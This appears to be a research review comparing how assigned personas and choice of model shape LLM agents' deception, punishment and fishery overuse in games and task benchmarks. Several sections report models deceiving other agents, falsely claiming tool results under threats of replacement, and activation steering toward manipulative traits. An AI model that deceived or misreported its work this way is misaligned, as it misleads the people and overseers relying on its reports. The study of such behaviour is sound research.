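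An agent's role can inflate the apparent effect of its persona. Suppose impostors deceive in 45% of their speeches and crewmates in 5%, and persona has no effect. If an experimenter makes every impostor a schemer and every crewmate a loyal friend, the deception rate will be 40 percentage points higher among schemers. If half the agents in each role are schemers and half are loyal friends, both personas will average 25%.

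*AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) used a design similar to the first, faulty one. It gave personalities to GPT-3.5-turbo agents playing *Among Us*. Five personalities were only for impostors, five others were only for crewmates, and one, which told the agent to pick a strategy at random, could go to either. In 20 games, GPT-4 labeled over 40% of impostors' speeches as deception, but few of the crewmates'. Because the two roles had mostly different personalities, this gap combines the effect of the role with any effect of the personalities.

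The impostor personalities also described the behavior that GPT-4 was counting. The "Lone Wolf" makes "concise, misleading statements", the "Manipulator" frames other players, and the "Cold Calculator" invents alibis. This is partly because the researchers had a language model summarize how winning agents behaved, then turned the summaries into personalities. An impostor that wins has usually misled somebody, so the descriptions amount to advice on how to mislead.

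Chi and colleagues counted wins and actions for each personality but not deceptive speeches. They found, for example, that the Paranoid and the Manipulator killed and spoke more often than the other impostors. The study is a useful early demonstration that personalities can change how agents play, but it doesn't show that any personality makes an agent more deceptive.

### Personas that tell the agent to deceive

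A persona can include an instruction to deceive even when every player has the same role. *SAGE* (2026) uses two such characters as opponents in Liar's Dice, a game of bidding on hidden dice. The "Bluffer" prompt describes a player who makes bids sound stronger than the dice justify. The "Honest" prompt forbids bluffing and instructs the player to challenge the opponent when every legal raise would be a bluff. A difference in bluffing between these two would mostly measure how closely the model follows its prompt.

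Big Five personas can introduce deceit less openly. In a buying and selling game, *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) describes an agent low in conscientiousness and agreeableness as one that may use exaggerated or misleading information. Neither trait requires this, since a careless, disagreeable seller could just as easily be blunt about a product's faults.

An order to deceive inflates the persona effect and can make models look more alike. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), researchers told four models to scheme in a game where one agent advises another. All four used tactics such as hiding goals and withholding information at close to the maximum rate. A study that used only such prompts would find a very large effect of wording and almost no effect of the model, even if the models behaved very differently without the order.

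Models do not always play a deceptive role fully. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) includes eight such roles, with five versions of each role's prompt and 30 questions, giving 150 answers per role. Each agent answered alone, and a judge model decided which answers were fully in character. The published counts of fully in-character answers range from 47 for the "coverup operator" to 126 for the "gatekeeper".

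### Temperament under pressure to hide it

*MafiaPersona* comes closer to testing character. Seven agents play Mafia, each with a persona based on psychological research. A three-layer prompt describes the trait, the behavior that goes with it, and how it applies in the game. Revealing the trait in speech makes an agent less likely to survive, so agents have a reason to conceal it.

The researchers ran the game on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI. A highly neurotic persona made agents sound more nervous in all five families, with standardized differences, from largest to smallest, of 4.07, 2.79, 2.63, 2.16 and 1.80. All five effects are very large, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. Other traits also had effects in a consistent direction, with 46 combinations of persona and speech measure moving the same way in every family. This supports the weak version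 of the view that persona effects depend on the model, in which the model changes the size of an effect but not its direction.

The effects were harder to predict than to reproduce. About two-thirds of the researchers' 102 preregistered predictions matched the results. Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so a trait that greatly changes average speech may still be hard to recognize in an individual agent.

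Nervousness is not a measure of deception, because a nervous mafia member might lie as often as a calm one and just be easier to catch. The measured outcome is also close to what the prompt describes, as in the ADHD study.

The agents' private reasoning is more relevant. In 697 records, some signs of the persona appeared in this reasoning but not in speech, while attempts to make a good impression were stronger in speech. An agent that worries privately but talks calmly is mildly deceiving the others about itself. But this deception comes from the pressure to hide the trait, which applied to every persona, so the finding doesn't show that anxious characters deceive more than confident ones.

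Other studies that vary personality also don't measure lies. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) counted agreements and concessions in negotiations. In its refund dispute, highly agreeable agents reached a deal 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for agents low in extraversion or neuroticism. The split-or-steal study recorded exploitation, but stealing is deceptive only if the agent has led its partner to expect a split. The software behind *The Traitors* (2025), another hidden-role simulation, lets researchers assign personas, but in the first experiments they gave agents different roles and no personas.

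### A darker character inside one model

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tried to give a model a darker character and report that it became more exploitative but no more deceptive. Their main experiment altered the model's activations, as Ong and colleagues did to change agreeableness, so it did not test an assigned persona.

Berg and Lulla worked with Llama-3.3-70B and the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features with recognizable meanings, to find features they could adjust. They had the model answer 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then chose and strengthened three features that were much more active in the manipulative answers, with labels such as "manipulation and control".

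They then gave the model 12 short situations and scored its choices from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker behavior.

| Situation | Original model | Features strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Claiming credit for a team's work | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Letting a useful misunderstanding persist | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Retaliating for a public insult | 2.0 | 3.4 |
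| Letting a colleague take the blame | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concealing a car's defect from a buyer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average across all 12 situations rose from 1.38 to 2.15, an increase of 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Berg and Lulla report this as a standardized difference of 10.62, but that figure is so large mainly because the five trials in each condition gave nearly identical answers.

The study counts only the last two situations in the table as deception. That division is debatable, because letting a useful misunderstanding persist is deception by omission and claiming credit for other people's work is close to lying. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, the altered model also became willing to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Some kinds of deception may therefore have increased.

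The researchers also used a game in which the model is given the payoffs of two options and recommends one to a trusting partner. Its answers were the same in every condition. They also stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two payoffs, which suggests a habit of recommending option B. The test therefore can't show whether a darker character lies more.

Berg and Lulla tested one actual persona. They told the unaltered model that it was "a deeply Machiavellian person" who manipulates others for personal gain, and its average score on the 12 situations rose to 4.83, or 58 of a possible 60 points. Since it missed only 2 points in total, it must have averaged at least 4 out of 5 on the two deception items, compared with 1 without the persona.

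The persona prompt therefore raised the scores that the change in activations did not change. This is the clearest evidence here that a persona can increase deception in a fixed model, but it is still weak because the prompt practically specified the answers, the model only stated what it would do, and there was no other agent to deceive. The activation results suggest that making a character darker need not affect every kind of misconduct equally.

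### Four rooms and one secret

Differences between models are much easier to find. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in a version of Minecraft with four rooms to choose from. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two sharing a room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing.

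One agent learns which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The prompt contains no persona for the informed agent and no instruction to deceive. It does include an instruction for every agent to maximize its score, and it labels the information secret, so the informed agent has an incentive to stay silent but doesn't have to. The informed agent can also win honestly by warning everyone and then claiming a food room for itself.

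Each of eight models was the informed agent in 49 runs with the same mix of opponents, so the models can be compared fairly. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in every run, and GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in 6%, a spread of 94 percentage points. Opus proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs and Fable did so in 82%. Grok more often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there (69%), while Terra usually named the room outright (78%).

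A model's developer was a poor predictor of how often it deceived. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of runs, although it belongs to the same family as Terra, and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 59%. The more capable models in a family were not more honest.

The spread is this large because the definition of deception includes silence. An agent made a false statement about a room, or about what it knew, in only one of the 392 runs, so the models would have looked almost identical if the definition had covered only explicit lies.

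Deception also made less difference to the uninformed agents than the deception rates suggest. At least one of them entered the death room in 94% of all runs, and in 81% of the runs where the informed agent had named the room. Uninformed agents often doubted the warning, and those that voiced doubt entered the room about twice as often as those that didn't.

Casey and colleagues changed the prompt in two further sets of runs, neither time by changing a persona. In the first, they told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room. Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to 0% and Opus's from 100% to 18%, but Fable's and Grok's stayed high. The researchers think the uninformed agents pressed the others to say who knew. Under this pressure, false statements became more common, appearing in 42 runs, and Grok was the informed agent in most of them.

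In the second set, they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Opus's rate fell to 76%, and no other model's rate changed by more than ten percentage points. Changing the wording can therefore have as large an effect as changing the model, or almost none, depending on the content of the wording and the model used.

The researchers also tried to reduce deception by pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of runs without this intervention and in 0% at the strongest setting. Berg and Lulla may have found no change in deception because they strengthened features for a dark character rather than for dishonesty, although the two experiments also used different models and tests.

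### False reports at work

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured deception by agents working alone on professional tasks. In one example, an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement. Other inducements offer a reward, make cheating harder to detect, or make honesty conflict with another goal.

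The tasks involve reporting tool results, writing code, or keeping accurate records over a long project. Under inducement, deception rates for the nine models ranged from 27% to 81% in tool use, 11% to 68% in coding and 48% to nearly 100% in long projects. The table compares these gaps between models with the average effect of the inducement. It also divides the variation among the 18 rates for each kind of task, using the same method as the earlier examples.

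| Task | Average rise from neutral | Gap between models, neutral | Gap between models, induced | Inducement share | Model share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 42 points | 22 points | 54 points | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Coding | 28 points | 21 points | 57 points | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Long projects | 56 points | 57 points | 52 points | 67% | 21% | 12% |

The inducement accounts for more of the variation than the model does in all three, even though the gaps between models are large. But Xu and colleagues wrote the inducements to encourage deception, so assigning a temperament without mentioning honesty would probably have a smaller effect.

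A model's deception rate without an inducement also poorly predicts its rate with one. In long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral runs and Claude Opus 5 in 58%. Under inducement, Grok's rate rose to nearly 100% and Opus's to 83%. The models' ranking also changes between tasks. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had the highest rates under inducement in coding but were among the four lowest in tool use.

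Claude Fable 5 judged the runs. It could favor the three models from its own developer, though its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100.

*AgentDecept* (2026) also found that deception rates differed markedly between models using tools under pressure, with Gemini 3.1 Pro having the highest. In the negotiations in *PieArena* (2026), Grok-4 agents lied at a rate of about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro agents at about 40%. Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share of the gains, so even an agent without a persona has a reason to lie.

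Like those in *Hidden in Plain Text*, the scores in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reflect skill rather than how often a model lies. Models are ranked by their wins in a small version of Mafia, where smaller models repeatedly beat their developers' flagships. Such a ranking can't be compared with a persona's effect on how often an agent lies.

### Persona spread and model spread

The evidence that models differ in deception is far stronger than the evidence that personas affect it, partly because of which experiments researchers have run. Most model comparisons use agents without personas, and most persona experiments don't measure deception. No row of the table below has usable figures for both the persona effect and the difference between models.

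A direct test would be fairly easy to run. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announce an action and then choose what to do, so broken promises are simple to count. The prompt describes each agent only as "an agent in a strategic game". Researchers could add a temperament that does not mention honesty, such as anxious or competitive, and test the same temperaments on several models. They could do the same with the informed agent in *Four Bridges*, where the opponents are already balanced.

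In the table, "no study" marks a comparison that no published experiment appears to have made.

| Measure | Spread between personas | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive speeches in *Among Us* (Chi and colleagues) | No usable figure, because personality and role changed together | One model only |
| Nervous speech in Mafia, which is not deception (*MafiaPersona*) | 1.80 to 4.07 standard deviations, depending on the model family | No separate figure |
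| Stated willingness to deceive, scored 1 to 5 (Berg and Lulla) | At least 3 points, from a persona that describes a manipulator | One model only |
| Deception about the death room (Casey and colleagues) | No study | 94 percentage points |
| False reports under inducement (Xu and colleagues) | No study | 52 to 57 percentage points, depending on the task |
| Lies in negotiation (*PieArena*) | No study | About 29 percentage points between Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro |

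## Sanctioning: who punishes, and how personas change it

One measure of sanctioning has usable figures for both personas and models, which none of the deception measures had. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) ran the same five personas on 17 models in a bargaining game. The persona explained more of the variation in how fairly agents treated a partner than the model did. But it explained only about a tenth as much as the model did of the variation in whether agents punished a partner for being unfair.

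A persona's effect on punishment is hard to predict. A kind agent might penalize a bully to protect the victim, or let the bully off. A selfish agent might refuse to give up anything to punish a wrongdoer, or it might punish because it enjoys the other player's loss.

### Games in which punishment has a price

An agent that cares only about its own payoff should never give up any of it to punish a stranger it won't meet again. Researchers use several games to test whether agents do this.

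In third-party punishment, an onlooker watches one player treat another badly and can pay to reduce the offender's winnings. The onlooker has lost nothing and gets no money back.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer.

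In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose seven players start with 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. A player gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so it does better by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. But the players end with 32 tokens each if they all contribute everything, and only 20 each if nobody contributes.

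Some versions of the game add a stage in which players can pay to fine one another. Fines can discourage free riders, just as they can protect a shared fishery. But they also tempt each player to let somebody else pay for the punishment.

### An onlooker with $2 to spend

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, recreated a human experiment on third-party punishment with GPT-4o agents. One player starts with $10 and can share it with another, but the experimenters programmed it to share nothing. An onlooker sees this and can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player.

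Without personas, 100% of the onlookers paid to punish. The temperature was 1.0, which is fairly high, so low sampling randomness does not explain the uniform result. If an agent without a persona is playing the model's default Assistant, then GPT-4o's Assistant punished selfishness every time.

Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a name, age, gender, occupation, background and list of traits. Grace Okonjo, for example, directs a non-profit and is altruistic and optimistic about human nature. James Miller is a corporate executive who is calculating, manipulative and interested only in personal gain. The researchers also added a "theory of mind" step, in which they asked agents to consider what the other player was like and how that player might respond.

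| Agents | Share that punished |
|---|---|
| No personas | 100% |
| Personas and theory of mind, decision public | 64.8% |
| Personas and theory of mind, decision private | 48.9% |

In the public version, the experimenters told onlookers that their next partner would learn whether they had punished. The punishment rate with personas was 35 percentage points lower than without them. Making the decision private lowered it by another 16 points.

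Some of the 35 points could come from the theory-of-mind step, since the agents without personas did not have it. The persona prompt also came close to stating a motive, because it gave each agent a "cooperation tendency" and asked how the agent weighed trust and fairness against its own payoff. If an executive is described as caring only about personal gain, his refusal to spend $2 on a stranger follows from that description.

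The size of the drop also depends on the mix of personas. A group with more charity directors would presumably have punished more. The published rates pool all the personas, so they do not show how often agents like Okonjo punished compared with agents like Miller. That difference could be much larger than 35 points.

In a second stage, a new partner sent each onlooker money, the experimenters tripled it, and the onlooker decided how much to return. Agents that had punished returned 55% on average, compared with 45% for agents that had not punished, which suggests that more generous agents were more likely to punish. But a single line about cooperation in the persona could produce both behaviors, so this is weak evidence that the agents had a consistent moral character beyond the one in their prompts.

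Cross and colleagues read the 48.9% who punished in private as a sign of intrinsic moral motivation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o punishes by default, and any persona that gives it no reason to save the $2 may leave that default in place.

The experiment used only GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the persona matters more than the model. A model that never punished by default might need a persona to start punishing, rather than to stop.

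### Voting a member out

Cross and colleagues also ran a public goods game in which groups of four could exclude a member. Players got 10 points a round for six rounds and could send notes about one another to future partners. In one version, any player who received two votes sat out the next round and earned nothing.

The researchers reported how much agents contributed rather than how often they voted to exclude someone, so the results show how agents responded to the threat of a sanction. The table gives average contributions out of a possible 60 points.

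| Agents | Basic game | Notes only | Notes and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas or theory of mind | 24.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| Personas and theory of mind | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| The same, plus a prompt to pursue their own earnings | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |

Personas and theory of mind together raised contributions by only 3 to 4 points, and the threat of exclusion added almost nothing to the effect of the notes. The instruction to think selfishly about long-term earnings cut contributions in the basic game by more than half, and the threat of exclusion then raised them by about 5 points. The motive described to an agent can therefore determine whether sanctions are useful at all, since sanctions have little to correct when agents already cooperate.

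### Rejecting an unfair split

Ferraz and colleagues used an ultimatum game with €40. The proposer could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. In separate runs, the responder faced the €8 offer and could accept it or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

The personas came from the Dark Factor of Personality, psychologists' measure of how far someone puts their own interests first at other people's expense. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy share this tendency. The researchers wrote personas at five levels, from level 1, where an agent rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain, to level 5, where it is ruthless and may enjoy other people's suffering.

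The 17 openly available models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families and a group derived from Mistral's models. Ferraz and colleagues ran 1,000 agents per level on each model, in each role and at two temperatures. The temperature made almost no difference.

| Dark-factor level | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders rejecting the €8 offer |
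|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 22% |
| 3 | 42% | 8% |
| 4 | 18% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 25% |

(The rejection rate for level 2 is worked out from the overall acceptance rate of 80%.)

Fair offers fell by 74 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. Rejections differed by at most 23 points, and agents at the two ends of the scale rejected more often than those in the middle. The researchers also divided up the variation in each decision:

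| Decision | Persona | Model | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to offer an equal split | 37.1% | 23.1% | 22.1% | 17.7% |
| Whether to accept the €8 offer | 4.0% | 42.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |

In the same game, with the same personas, models and sum of money, the persona therefore mattered more than the model for proposers' decisions, but the order was reversed for responders. A study that tested only one role would have missed this reversal.

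Whether the persona or the model matters more for offers also depends on the measure. The most generous model made equal offers 93.8% of the time and the least generous 2.1%, a gap of 92 points, compared with 74 points between personas. The persona still explains more of the variance, because the 92-point gap reflects only the two most extreme of the 17 models. Those two, from the DeepSeek and Gemma families, have 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and their rates are so close to 100% and 0% that the persona can hardly have affected them.

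As responders, five models accepted every offer at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 19.6%. Because nearly a third of the models never punish, a persona cannot explain much of the variation.

### Why the same persona changed offers more than rejections

Ferraz and colleagues argue that personality has less influence when a prompt spells out the payoffs, as it does for a responder choosing between €8 and nothing. But the proposer's prompt also spells them out. The difference is that the proposer doesn't know whether the responder will accept.

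A better explanation may be that the dark-factor descriptions favor one choice for a proposer but give a responder reasons both to accept and to reject. For a ruthless proposer, keeping €32 is the obvious choice. A responder might reject the offer out of a commitment to fairness or a desire to see others suffer, whereas plain self-interest is a reason to take the €8. Rejections were rarest at level 3, whose description includes neither a strong commitment to fairness nor a wish to harm anyone. The researchers instead suggest that safety training makes models resist the most selfish descriptions, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

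Their second set of prompts supports the idea that the persona's text has to point to an action. They rewrote the descriptions for five of the models to include how the character would see the offer. In the new descriptions, fair-minded responders believe that unpunished greed leads to more exploitation, and ruthless ones think that €8 is better than nothing. The new prompt also told responders that this was their only chance to punish the proposer.

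Darker agents on these five models tended to accept less often under the original wording (an average correlation of −0.29 between darkness and acceptance) but more often under the new wording (a correlation of +0.46). A few sentences about the offer therefore reversed the relationship between a dark personality and punishment.

The direction of the effect also differed between models under the original wording. On Qwen 2.5, darker agents were much more likely to reject the offer (correlation with acceptance −0.69), but the average correlation across models was slightly positive, so darker agents on some other models must have rejected it less often. This supports the strong version of the view that persona effects depend on the model better than the agreeableness studies do. In the proposer's role, darker personas made all 17 models less fair, although the correlations ranged from −0.04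 to −0.87.

The persona's 4% share understates its influence, because a persona's opposite effects on different models count toward the 26% interaction share instead. Adding that whole share to the persona's would give 30%, below the model's 42%.

Responders' written justifications changed even when their decisions didn't. Across the two roles, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, and responders showed the shift too. A researcher who judged these agents by their explanations would have concluded that personas had a large effect on punishment.

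A smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 gave more extreme results. Both models always offered an equal split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. As responders, GPT-5.1 agents accepted every offer at every level, while GPT-4.1's decisions changed erratically from one level to the next. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in any of these sanctioning experiments, so there is little evidence about how the strongest current models punish.

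The study's comparison with people is less useful because the paper contradicts itself. According to its introduction, people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more readily, but in its results section they reject them more.

### A guard's power to punish

An occupation can come with the power to punish. Campedelli and colleagues (2024) had models play guards and prisoners in conversations based on the Stanford prison experiment, a 1971 study in which students took those roles. According to *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), the guard persona alone produced toxic and dehumanizing language, without any instruction to harm the prisoner.

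This suggests that an occupation can change an agent's behavior in ways its prompt doesn't specify. But abusive language is not a sanction in the sense used for the other games. A guard can insult a prisoner without penalizing him, or take away his exercise time without insulting him. "Guard" is also both a character and a position of authority, so a model may be responding to the stereotype of a prison guard, to the power, or to both. The experiments that gave impostors and crewmates different personalities have the same weakness.

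Yehia and colleagues also describe a replication of Milgram's obedience experiment by Aher and colleagues (2023), in which models playing the participants followed an authority's instructions to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks. Because the order to punish was explicit, the result shows more about obedience than about the personas.

### How often different models punish

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared third-party punishment in five models. One player divides $30 with another. The agent can accept the division and receive $10, or spend up to $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. Each agent made 60 such decisions, which varied in the cost of punishing and the unfairness of the division.

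DeepSeek-v3 agents punished most, and they punished unfair divisions almost regardless of what it cost them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents punished clearly unfair divisions but not fair ones, and their average rates were close to those of the human participants. Llama-3-8B agents punished often but distinguished less between mild and serious unfairness. Qwen-2.5-7B agents rarely punished. The paper shows these rates only in charts, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

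In the general setup, each of these agents had a persona with an age, an occupation, an income and scores for traits such as empathy and agreeableness, all drawn from the same distributions for every model. Because the populations of personas were similar, the differences between models are evidence that the choice of model has an effect even when agents have personalities. Zhou and colleagues analyzed how the traits affected decisions such as donating and volunteering, but not how they affected punishment, though the same data might have allowed it.

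*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used no personas. Seven agents played 15 rounds of the public goods game with 20 tokens each and a pot that grew by 60%. Before each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group could spend another 20 tokens, each of which either added 1 to another member's payoff or removed 3 from it.

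| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
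| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini systematically avoided the sanctioning group, but o3-mini on its medium setting chose it every time. Yehia and colleagues' summary of the study, that such models systematically avoided the group, is therefore not true of all of them. As o3-mini's amount of reasoning increased, the rate at which it chose the group rose from 43% to 100% and then fell to 70%, so more reasoning did not steadily make agents avoid sanctions. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from a single run each, compared with five for the others.

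Agents that join the group also don't necessarily punish anyone. Llama agents nearly always joined but gave about 17 rewards for every punishment. The o3-mini agents on the high setting joined less often but punished almost as much as they rewarded. People in the original human experiment gave 1.66 punishments per reward, a higher ratio than agents on any model. The ratio doesn't show whom the agents punished, because a fine on a generous member counts the same as a fine on a free rider.

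The o1-mini groups collapsed over time, as contributions fell toward zero and agents left the sanctioning group. Agents in collapsing groups were more likely to say they made a choice to keep things simple. Some of them may have been avoiding complicated rules rather than the cost of enforcing a norm.

Not every model shows that decline. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran public goods games on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Contributions stayed flat or rose over the rounds at every size, whereas people's contributions fall. Teo argues that these models respond to the general type of game and don't revise their behavior as they see what others do. If that is right, such agents might change their behavior when a punishment rule is announced, but they would not change it in response to being fined.

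The task can change a model's rate of punishment as much as any persona has. GPT-4o agents without personas always punished in Cross and colleagues' experiment, where they could only punish or do nothing. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, where they could also reward, they gave almost entirely rewards. DeepSeek-V3 agents were the harshest of the five models as onlookers but gave about 20 rewards per punishment in the public goods game. This is partly because neither model's groups in that game contained any free riders, so there was much less to punish. But the agents could also influence each other with rewards, and a test that offers only punishment can't measure how often they would prefer to reward.

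## Overuse of shared resources

Every round of a public goods game starts with new tokens, so one selfish round does no lasting damage. In a fishery, each ton agents take this month leaves fewer fish to breed, and a greedy group can permanently destroy its own income. Even an agent that cares only about its own long-run catch has a reason to limit what it takes now, provided the others do too.

### How the fishing task works

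Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that other researchers have since reused. In its main version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the simulator carries out all five decisions at once.
2. The simulator reveals what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely.
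3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the run ends.

If each agent catches 10 tons in the first month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the group can repeat this all year for a total of 120 tons each. If each agent catches 15 tons, only 25 tons remain, and they grow back to 50. The same catch in the second month would empty the lake. Agents that take everything at once get 20 tons each.

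Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, up to a maximum of 12. Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit. As printed, the formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, which is half the stock. The published results instead fit a comparison with each agent's equal share of that limit, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. In a later test, five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake by taking 20 tons each and scored 100% over-usage, though each catch was far below the group limit of 50 tons.

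### How far the models differed

Piatti and colleagues gave all the agents the same instructions, which were meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation, and varied only the model. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Each figure averages 15 runs, five in the fishery and five in each of two similar scenarios.

| Model | Survival time | Runs that lasted 12 months | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|
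| GPT-4o | 9.3 months | 53% | 11% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 6.9 months | 47% | 21% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.6 months | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen-110B | 4.5 months | 20% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 3.9 months | 7% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 month | 0% | 20% |

Seven other models lasted between 1.0 and 1.8 months. Over-usage measures the damage poorly because it counts greedy catches, not their size. Llama-3-8B had a lower over-usage score than Qwen-110B but never got past the first month. One or two agents that take nearly everything can wipe out a lake's fish even when the rest fish modestly.

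Much of the difference in survival time between models seems to reflect foresight rather than greed. Models' accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch, tested outside the simulation, accounted for 92% of the variation. Average survival rose by four months when a sentence was added to each agent's memory giving the sustainable limit and warning that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with eight of the original models, three times each. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all 12 months and the other six collapsed within two months, matching the original successes and failures. The rerun confirms the split between strong and weak models but not the averages in the table, which also cover the two other scenarios. With the added sentence about the limit, GPT-3.5 lasted 12 months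 instead of 1, as long as GPT-4o, without any change of persona or model.

### One greedy agent or one weaker model

Piatti and colleagues gave a selfish persona to one agent in a group. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, then a fifth joined, assigned to maximize its own profit with no concern for the others' welfare. Average survival was 6.6 months, compared with 9.3 in the standard version, and over-usage rose from 11% to 16%. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

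The newcomer also had no information about the group's earlier discussions, so some of the 2.7-month drop may come from that gap rather than from the selfish goal. Testing a newcomer without a selfish goal would have separated the two effects.

Curvo and colleagues changed the model behind some of the agents instead. Groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents or five DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted 12 months. Replacing one GPT-4-turbo agent with a GPT-4o-mini agent cut survival to 3.7 months, but the same replacement in a DeepSeek-V3 group left survival at 12 months. Replacing a second DeepSeek-V3 agent cut survival to 6.3 months, and replacing a third cut it to 1 month.

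In one of these groups, a selfish motive in one agent therefore did more harm than a weaker model, but in the other it did less. The comparison is rough because the motive test averaged three scenarios, while the model test used only the fishery.

### Altruistic and selfish villagers

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied the motive and the model across whole groups. Ten villagers share a lake and must each eat a fixed amount of fish a day. They choose how hard to fish, see one another's efforts and earnings, and may pay to penalize someone. Each then rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the village, and the group votes on the proposals.

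The persona is one sentence that serves as the agent's first personal strategy. An altruistic agent might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations" and a selfish one with "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Each group was all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. The researchers ran each type of group on seven models, ten times per combination, in a harsh lake where fish stocks regrow slowly and a rich one where they regrow quickly. Runs lasted up to 50 rounds.

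These are the shares of the variation in survival time:

| Lake | Model | Population | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 6% | 2% | 11% | 81% |
| Rich | 28% | 2% | 4% | 66% |

With 210 runs per lake, chance alone would produce shares of about 3% for the model, 1% for the population and 6% for their interaction. The model therefore mattered much more than the population in the rich lake. In the harsh lake, neither mattered much, and the interaction had the largest share. With Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, altruistic groups lasted longer there, while groups on the smaller models collapsed early whatever their motive.

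In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish personas, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. A run ends when the first villager dies, so a short survival time can mean that the group fished too little rather than too much. An altruistic persona could therefore shorten survival even while reducing overuse.

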